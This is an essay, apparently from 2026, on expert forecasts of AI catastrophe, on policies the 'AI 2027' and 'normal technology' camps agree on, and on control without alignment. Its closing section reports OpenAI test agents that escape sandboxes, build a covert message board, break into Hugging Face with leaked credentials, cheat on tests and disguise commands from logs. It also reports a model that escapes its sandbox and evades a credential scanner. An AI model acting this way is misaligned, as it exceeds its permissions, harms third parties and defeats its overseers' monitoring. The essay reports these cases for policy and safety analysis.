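In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Two people who agree with everything in the table could still give estimates for 2100 that differ by a factor of five, just because they expect different rates of progress. In their written reasons, forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before so many people died.

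Some harms look serious whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected that figure to be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. So even someone who expects slow progress has a good reason to want better defences against cybercrime.

### A survey that included mitigation

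In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts from 37 countries estimate risks with and without extra mitigation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but each expert estimated only the risks they knew about.

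For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

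Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks were above 10%, although none was below 5%. These are the average estimates for three of the largest risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
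| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

If a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities cost only the $100 billion minimum, lowering its probability from 21.5% to 12% would be worth $9.5 billion. But these figures are weak evidence that any particular measure is worth taking. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, how feasible they were or what side effects they might have. They also told the experts to assume that the efforts were cost-effective, which someone proposing a measure has to show. They named no measures in the scenario, so one expert may have been thinking of better security tests and another of an international treaty.

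The averages also don't show the low estimates, which matter most for a shared measure. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities. An average of 20% could come from a group in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which three-quarters say 1% and the rest say 77%. In the second group, a measure with a threshold of 5% would be worth taking on the average estimate but not on most people's own estimates. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone proposing a measure can check whether it is also worth taking on the low estimates.

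The estimates may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. A rough comparison with the institute's panel also suggests that the estimates are too high. The panel's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was an even chance that it would come by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by 2035. That figure covers harm from AI of any kind, and 50 deaths were enough to count. The Delphi experts gave a probability of 21.5% by 2030 to one risk alone, with a minimum of a million deaths. They could also count harm to democracy or privacy, which may explain part of the difference.

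Definitions make an even bigger difference when they are very strict. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much higher thresholds, for example 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. A newspaper could accurately report that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% or at 0.1%, depending on the definition it used.

### What AI researchers worry about most

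*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a large survey from University College London, asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, but because the question asked only for their top worry, this doesn't measure how many take extinction seriously. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Another 4% gave answers about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, which O’Donovan and colleagues counted separately from existential risk.

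O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention paid to long-term, speculative risks. It does show that most researchers have other priorities, but not how likely they think those risks are. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. An earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts did ask for probabilities, and roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes, as Field reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

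Both results also come from people who chose to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their survey ran in June and July 2024, so it can't show how the incidents of 2026 affected researchers' worries.

The answers suggest that measures against misuse of AI would find wide support. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. When the Delphi experts each chose three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%. Making it harder to use AI for cyberattacks would address a leading concern in both surveys, whatever people think about extinction. About two-thirds of the London survey's respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

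Field also surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future AI would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. The other saw it as an agent that might escape control and expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

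People who think an off switch will always work may see no need for a law about it, while those who expect AI to resist shutdown may doubt that such a law would help. Both groups could still support testing whether the switch works, since each expects the results to confirm its view.

Respondents agreed more about safety research. Some 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and just 17% said that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% also said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. A measure that both sides of the disagreement can support needs people with this combination of views, though agreeing that researchers should be concerned doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

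Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had respondents read a short text about AI, and their views barely changed. The sceptics of 2023 spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views either. More explanation might persuade some people, but a government shouldn't count on it to produce agreement.

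Like the London survey, Field's had a low response rate, about 10%. With 111 respondents, the exact percentages don't mean much.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single probability can hide how much someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you can be sure of only one star among the six sides, so the probability could be as low as one in six. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, so it could also be as high as four in six.

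Lohn proposes asking experts about AI risk in a similar way. Their answers would give three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe (C), how strongly it supports there being no catastrophe (N), and how much is unknown (I, for ignorance). Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

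| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and to be uncertain only because the outcome is partly random. The second has very little evidence either way, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% because the evidence against one outweighs the evidence for it by three to one.

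The threshold formula treats these experts the same because it uses only the 25%. But more testing would be of little use to the first expert, who has nothing left to learn. The second could learn a great deal, so they should be willing to pay more for incident reports and safety tests, and be more reluctant to commit to an expensive, irreversible measure. When officials ask an expert for a probability, they could also ask how much the expert thinks better evidence might change it.

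Lohn shows that even the two groups of 2023 could, mathematically, have agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe (C) and disagreed only about the evidence against it (N). The sceptics' 0.1% could come from C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995, and the worried group's 25% from the same C and N = 0.0015. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because each group had positive reasons for its view, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

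One problem with the method is that its results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets the probability the experts left open. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they know nothing about the rest, combining their views gives a belief of 32%. If they put the rest on there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody can measure. The method is meant to communicate the uncertainty better and may not be more accurate.

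### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject any use of these probabilities in policy. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' guesses and publish the totals.

They also think the guesses are likely to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high guesses. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster does better to choose a number from the high end of their range.

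Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare, unique or far off. A good practical reason to agree is that other people can challenge a probability once it is stated. A government that turns down the $0.5 billion measure in the worked example is acting as if the probability were below 0.05%, even if it never gives a figure.

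The objection still weakens part of the case for shared measures. The lowest estimate is also a guess, so a measure with a threshold only just below it has weak support. The objection weakens the case for the $50 billion measure even more, because only the high estimates ever justified it, and Narayanan and Kapoor trust those least.

The objection strengthens the case for measures that are worthwhile anyway. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it makes sense to choose measures that are worthwhile at either level. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", such as those they later supported in the joint statement in Asterisk. Their other condition, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, is stricter because it rules out a measure that has minor drawbacks and helps only if a catastrophe is coming.

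The objection also applies much less to smaller harms. Cybercrime happens every year, the FBI counts the reported losses, and anyone can check a forecast for 2028 in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this sort, such as predictions of AI's economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues about the expert panel. So a proposal to limit what AI agents can reach would be easier to defend if its supporters argued that the break-ins it would prevent were enough to justify it, and treated any reduction in the risk of extinction as an extra benefit.

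A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. A policy could meet that condition and still leave too much risk. The Delphi experts expected even a full set of pragmatic mitigations to leave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years. Saeri and colleagues say that would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

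## What people with opposed forecasts have agreed to do

Judges who disagree about what a constitution is for can still agree that it forbids a particular law. Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precautionary principles, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why it is right. People who want to protect an endangered species for its own sake can support the same law as people who want to protect it because it might yield a medicine. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in a similar way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain retold a remark that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on the rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

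An agreement like this is useful when a dispute can't be settled soon and the problem can't wait. The dispute over AI seems unlikely to be settled soon, since the sceptical and worried forecasters of 2023 barely changed their forecasts after eight weeks of debate. Whether the problem can wait is itself partly in dispute, but some problems are urgent on anyone's forecast. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about how society would cope with a far larger crisis in 2040 can both support rules against AI-generated disinformation today.

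These agreements can collapse without warning because nobody has said which assumptions they rest on. They can also end an argument too early, when continuing it would have led both sides to prefer a different measure. The swine flu advisers of 1976 had this problem when they agreed on vaccination without discussing how severe the pandemic might be. And people may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should build AI responsibly, rather than on a certificate that requires particular tests an inspector can check.

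### Two attempts in 2024

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, looked for measures that could unite people who fear extinction with people who care more about harms AI already causes, such as surveillance. They listed expertise in government, better measurement of what AI can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. People focused on current harms could use a record of incidents to see where to act now, for example, while people who fear extinction could use it to learn how stronger systems might fail. Arnold and Toner also suggested that federal agencies require certification by outside auditors for at least some of the AI systems the agencies buy.

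The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In October 2024 they jointly proposed four measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Companies would tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, and would publish the principles they train it to follow and their reasons for thinking it safe. No regulator would have to approve those reasons. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency partly because it had fewer downsides than other rules and more people were likely to support it.

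### The joint statement of 2025

Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects on the economy and society would take decades to arrive. The two groups of forecasters wrote the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025.

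In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft of the statement, and the others rewrote it until they all accepted it.

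They were looking for disagreement, so the result is more convincing than if they had tried to write something everyone could sign. But it comes from six people who were willing to talk to their opponents, and none of them would have to pay for an audit.

Both sides agreed that companies and governments should not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system should prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with more, and they see human control as central to using AI well. *AI 2027* warns that an AI with goals of its own could use such a position to cause a catastrophe. It accepts that handing over important decisions may make sense one day, but only after someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control.

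Both groups would require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures, and want independent auditors to evaluate the models during and after training. Narayanan and Kapoor justify this by pointing to industries such as meatpacking and steamboats, where customers could not judge safety for themselves and careless firms gained an advantage until governments regulated them. Kokotajlo argued in the 2024 proposal with Ball that a company might build a system of "world-changing capability" almost entirely in secret, leaving the public unable to debate what to do about it.

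Both reasons support stronger whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one of several ways to improve the poor evidence about how AI fails in practice. Someone who expects sudden progress inside a company can support it because an employee may be the only person able to warn outsiders.

The two groups also want more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to help organise defences that AI companies can't set up themselves, such as better protection for software that other firms make. *AI 2027* forecasts little time to respond to a dangerous change in what AI can do, so officials would need to be able to recognise one.

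Finally, they want governments to watch for secret and rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. *AI 2027* predicts that this will cause an "intelligence explosion". Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data to slow it down, but they admit that if self-improvement happens, their broader view of AI is more likely to be wrong, so watching for it would also test their forecast. Both groups think secrecy would make a rapid advance more dangerous because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response.

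### Whether control works without alignment

The two groups agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should develop controls that work without a solution, but they disagree about how long such controls will keep working.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training. They expect the same approach to help against an AI that acts against its developer's intentions. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect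 deception.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that controls suit the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and can buy time to find something better. It compares ordinary computer security with defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Ordinary security assumes that you know which parts of your system you can trust, that attackers have limited resources, and that they can't escape or overturn the law. An AI far more capable than people might violate all three assumptions. Spy agencies can't rely on computer security alone, so they also work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. Better defensive AI would not help if it was also misaligned, because it might make a deal with the attacking AI.

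Nobody can test that argument until such systems exist, but a related claim is easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor say a system that followed instructions too literally would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In response, the AI Futures Project cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after the social network X released an untested update.

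The Grok case shows that a large company may skip the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It also partly supports their approach, since people noticed the fault immediately and the company took the chatbot down within hours. The approach is least convincing for a model that behaves well in minor uses because it detects that they are tests.

### Whether drastic restrictions make things worse

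Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as developer licences and bans on open-weight models. They think enforcement would have to become harsher over time, because the methods are widely known and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

They also think success would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. And if AI is a normal technology, the main danger is that people will use it to exploit or dominate others, which concentrated control would make easier.

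For this reason they say compromise between the two camps is "unlikely to work". Central control might contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks they care about most. Spreading open models would reduce those risks but might release an uncontrollable superintelligence. They propose three groups of "no regret" policies that should help in either case, and a disputed fourth group that includes promoting open models. They would pursue the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course.

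In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained on their blog, *AI as Normal Technology*, which government actions they consider extraordinary. An action is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is fairly mild, and they say it could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips a "modest intervention", although their 2025 essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They still doubt that these controls stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

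The AI Futures Project prefers rules for companies and treaties between countries, and denies that it wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It expects corporate models to become dangerous long before open ones. It argues that a treaty to slow AI development in both the United States and China would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misalignment. It also doubts that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to a crisis. It compares this to tightening sanctions on terrorists, which is easier for a government to do with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

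Experts also disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this label to the way some people dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predictions of a pandemic rested on unproven assumptions. The comparison relies on a single case chosen with hindsight, which the AI Futures Project partly acknowledges by mentioning the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But if a risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, that is a reason to fund research into it.

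In July 2026 the project proposed a much stronger measure, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would slow research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow down, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said the aim was to avoid the risks so that people could enjoy the growth.

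A slowdown would depend on each country being able to check that the other was complying. No technology for this is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. So someone could accept the project's whole case about superintelligence and still doubt that its treaty would work soon.

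### The forecasts that events overtook

Everyone who signed the joint statement expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast proved wrong in less than a year. During 2026, AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics largely on their own, and in August Fist and colleagues wrote that AI "regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in math".

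The signatories had also expected that AI would not work autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything people can. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the code or logs, but accepted there was "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods.

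Most of the agreed measures did not depend on these forecasts. One was to keep AI away from critical systems, because training doesn't reliably make it behave as intended and tests often miss when it doesn't. Making AI more capable solves neither problem and probably makes people more tempted to hand over control. Audits and whistleblower protection become more useful when AI improves faster, since outsiders' knowledge goes out of date sooner. Watching for self-improvement matters more now that AI can do some research without help.

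One point in the statement did depend on slow progress. The signatories agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its weaknesses. But they were picturing AI that mostly acts as a tool, and an agent that works for days without supervision can do more harm before anyone notices. Building expertise in government is still worth doing, but officials who thought they had until 2029 to hire people may now have less time.

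The agreement therefore survived a large surprise better than it might have. In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their "normal technology" view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if AI that can do virtually everything people can is in use within a decade. The statement sets no similar test for the *AI 2027* view. A reader commenting on the statement asked which observations over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Its authors wrote that they were still working on ways to tell which of their two predicted futures was arriving.

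### Common ground without the opponents

RAND took a more abstract approach in March 2026. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives as they come to live alongside it, and the international order stays stable enough for them to arrange this. Yuan (2026), in a summary with the same title from Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights the idea that the United States and China both want to avoid futures that end their "capacity for self-determination".

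The joint statement did not try to bring rival countries together, which could matter a great deal for a treaty. It is also an agreement about goals, so people can share its aims and still disagree about what to do next. For example, an American who wants to win a race against China and one who wants to pause the race could both say they are protecting self-determination.

For its paper *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, instead had evaluators rate more than forty specific measures for Europe against five possible futures. In these, AI progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, countries cooperate after a serious incident or credible warning, or AI automates its own development. The evaluators also considered how urgent, politically achievable and difficult each measure was, and the centre kept twenty. Several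 of these resemble measures in the joint statement, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and investing in safety research.

Other measures would probably divide the two camps. The centre recommends faster permits for large computing facilities and a European institution with enough computing power to train advanced models. Both could make sense for Europe in all five futures, but someone who wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 might think they would make the delay harder. A measure can therefore do well in every future that one team considers and still fail to persuade people outside the team, which makes asking real opponents to sign something a harder test.

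### Agreed, partly agreed and disputed

The table sorts the main measures by how far the *AI 2027* and "normal technology" groups agree on them.

| Measure | Agreement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous control of critical systems by today's AI | Agreed | When to relax the limit |
| Whistleblower protection | Agreed | Details of the law |
| Incident reporting | Agreed | Who has to report what |
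| AI expertise in government | Agreed | How much to spend |
| Transparency | In name but not in strength | Who sees what, and how soon |
| Independent audits | In name but not in strength | What happens after a bad result |
| Safety research | In name but not in strength | Which kinds get more money |
| Watching for secret self-improvement | In name but not in strength | What a government does if it finds some |
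| Relying on controls while alignment is unsolved | Disputed | Whether they hold for much stronger AI |
| Promoting open-weight models | Disputed | Whether they make society safer |
| Slowing AI development by treaty | Disputed | Whether it is necessary or enforceable |

"Transparency" means different things in different proposals. In the joint statement, it means that companies disclose their safety measures and report on why they believe their systems are safe. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to *Plan A*, discusses who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres, as part of a deal between countries that don't trust each other. Fist and colleagues want laws on incident reports and risk management, but would let companies decide what to publish about the science of AI and about how much of their research they have automated.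 A "transparency law" could therefore satisfy the signatories of the joint statement but provide almost nothing that *Plan A* needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both support safety research in general, but they would divide a fixed budget very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it, and presented this as a healthy compromise. The AI Futures Project replied that papers on topics like bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

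### Whether agreement selects for weak measures

Sceptics will not support burdensome measures, so a search for common ground may leave only measures too weak to prevent a catastrophe. There is some evidence that people search this way. Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency partly because it was acceptable, and the Centre for Future Generations set aside politically difficult options, though it made exceptions such as a single European capital market, which it rated as politically hard to achieve.

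A company's support for a rule can also suggest that the rule is weak, since a rule that a company finds easy to live with may not change its behavior much. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* backs disclosure rules because people disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic and the rules would provide evidence on whether more regulation is needed. This is close to the argument for acting on early signs, and the rules would cover Anthropic itself. Anthropic may be right, but it also describes its proposal as "preserving private sector agility".

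A version of the earlier example shows how much the worried expert could lose by settling for a warning system. A catastrophe would again cost $10 trillion, and the sceptic puts its probability at 0.1% while the worried expert puts it at 25%. Suppose a strong measure costs $500 billion and would halve the probability. The measure is worth its cost if the probability is above 10%, so the worried expert wants it now and expects a net gain of $750 billion, while the sceptic refuses.

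The worried expert and the sceptic compromise on a warning system that costs almost nothing. If a catastrophe is coming, the system has a 20% chance of giving a warning, and the government then takes the strong measure. The worried expert's expected gain is $225 billion, less than a third of what acting at once would bring. The sceptic's is about $900 million if there are no false alarms. But a false alarm would waste $500 billion, so if the chance of one is above about 0.18%, the sceptic should refuse to let a warning trigger the measure automatically.

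The worried expert is right that the compromise gives up most of the protection, though it is still far better than nothing. How much it protects depends on how reliable the warnings are and whether anyone acts on them. The joint statement calls for governments to watch for an intelligence explosion but doesn't specify a response. Fist and colleagues go a little further by proposing thresholds for the risk from AI that automates AI research. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving people and computing power from that research to safety work, but wouldn't be required to move them.

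The signatories of the joint statement say people should not give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. If governments enforced this strictly, it might be one of the most demanding AI rules anyone has proposed. It could stop companies from handing their research over to AI, which the signatories note OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to do. The measure was easy to agree on partly because nobody had to say how much power is too much or who would check, and some of the support might disappear once a regulator decided either question.

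Inexpensive measures can also make stronger ones possible later. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. The sceptic's expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion, so one year of that budget is worth paying for if it removes at least 0.84% of the risk. Their think tank also wants the center to help develop technology for verifying agreements between countries. It is unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but wants the technology ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

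A sceptic may oppose verification technology because a treaty to slow AI down becomes more likely once countries can enforce it. But sceptics also have a reason to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that fail to invest in defences across society will be forced into extraordinary actions that are more burdensome and less effective. On this view, people who dislike drastic restrictions should be among the keenest supporters of modest measures. A worried person could fear instead that passing a few modest laws will make politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger.

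## The AI incidents of 2026 and how the early signs were handled

In 2026, several organisations had the chance to notice early signs of AI risk and act on them. The best documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff saw and decided in the two months before it.

### From the first signs to the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its research models in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent can reach. It intended many of the tasks to run without internet access and most of the agents to work alone. The agents could install software from an internal package service, which could connect to the internet.

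On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried to get them by breaking into the package service, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that, around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

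On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, gained administrator access to the package service. The next day a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

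The agents' activity overloaded the package service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the main flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

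Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials to get into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

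Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI found out through an alert on 19 July about a different attack, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

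OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the answer by cheating, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

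### A stop is cheap but may not be enough

Stopping the run on 27 June would have caused little disruption, since no customer relied on it. The company went without its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July anyway while it repaired the package service.

Those two days also show that a stop can achieve very little. The agents were back online about a day after the restart because nobody had looked for the underlying cause. The repair closed the routes they had used but left the model unchanged. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that they did this more often as one of the model's training runs went on. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had been in training while the first board was active.

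A stop on 27 June would therefore have prevented the break-in only if staff had used the time to find out why the agents kept doing this, or had moved the tests to an environment the agents could not get out of. A stop in late May might have done more, because the model was still in training and OpenAI could have removed some of the rewards for this behaviour before the model had fully learned it.

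People at OpenAI had most of the information they needed to diagnose the problem. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May, and other responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it.

OpenAI needed days to shut everything down after deciding to do so. Responders began stopping the tests within hours of investigating the 19 July alert, but they did not report until 23 July that every job using the research model and closely related models had stopped. On 29 July, staff found one more version still running. Agents from a different model had also found keys that earlier agents left behind, and on 19 July they used them to regain administrator access. To shut a model down, a company has to know where all the copies are and what they have left behind. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across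 the whole company.

The developer's records may also be less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, so the two findings may be about different records. If agents can alter the only detailed record, a developer that stops a run can't count on working out afterwards what happened.

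### A case that OpenAI handled differently

In the same months, OpenAI acted much sooner on warning signs from another model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. A few staff were trying it out under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then also published them on a public website. In another case, it got past a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential.

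OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can halt them. When staff replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

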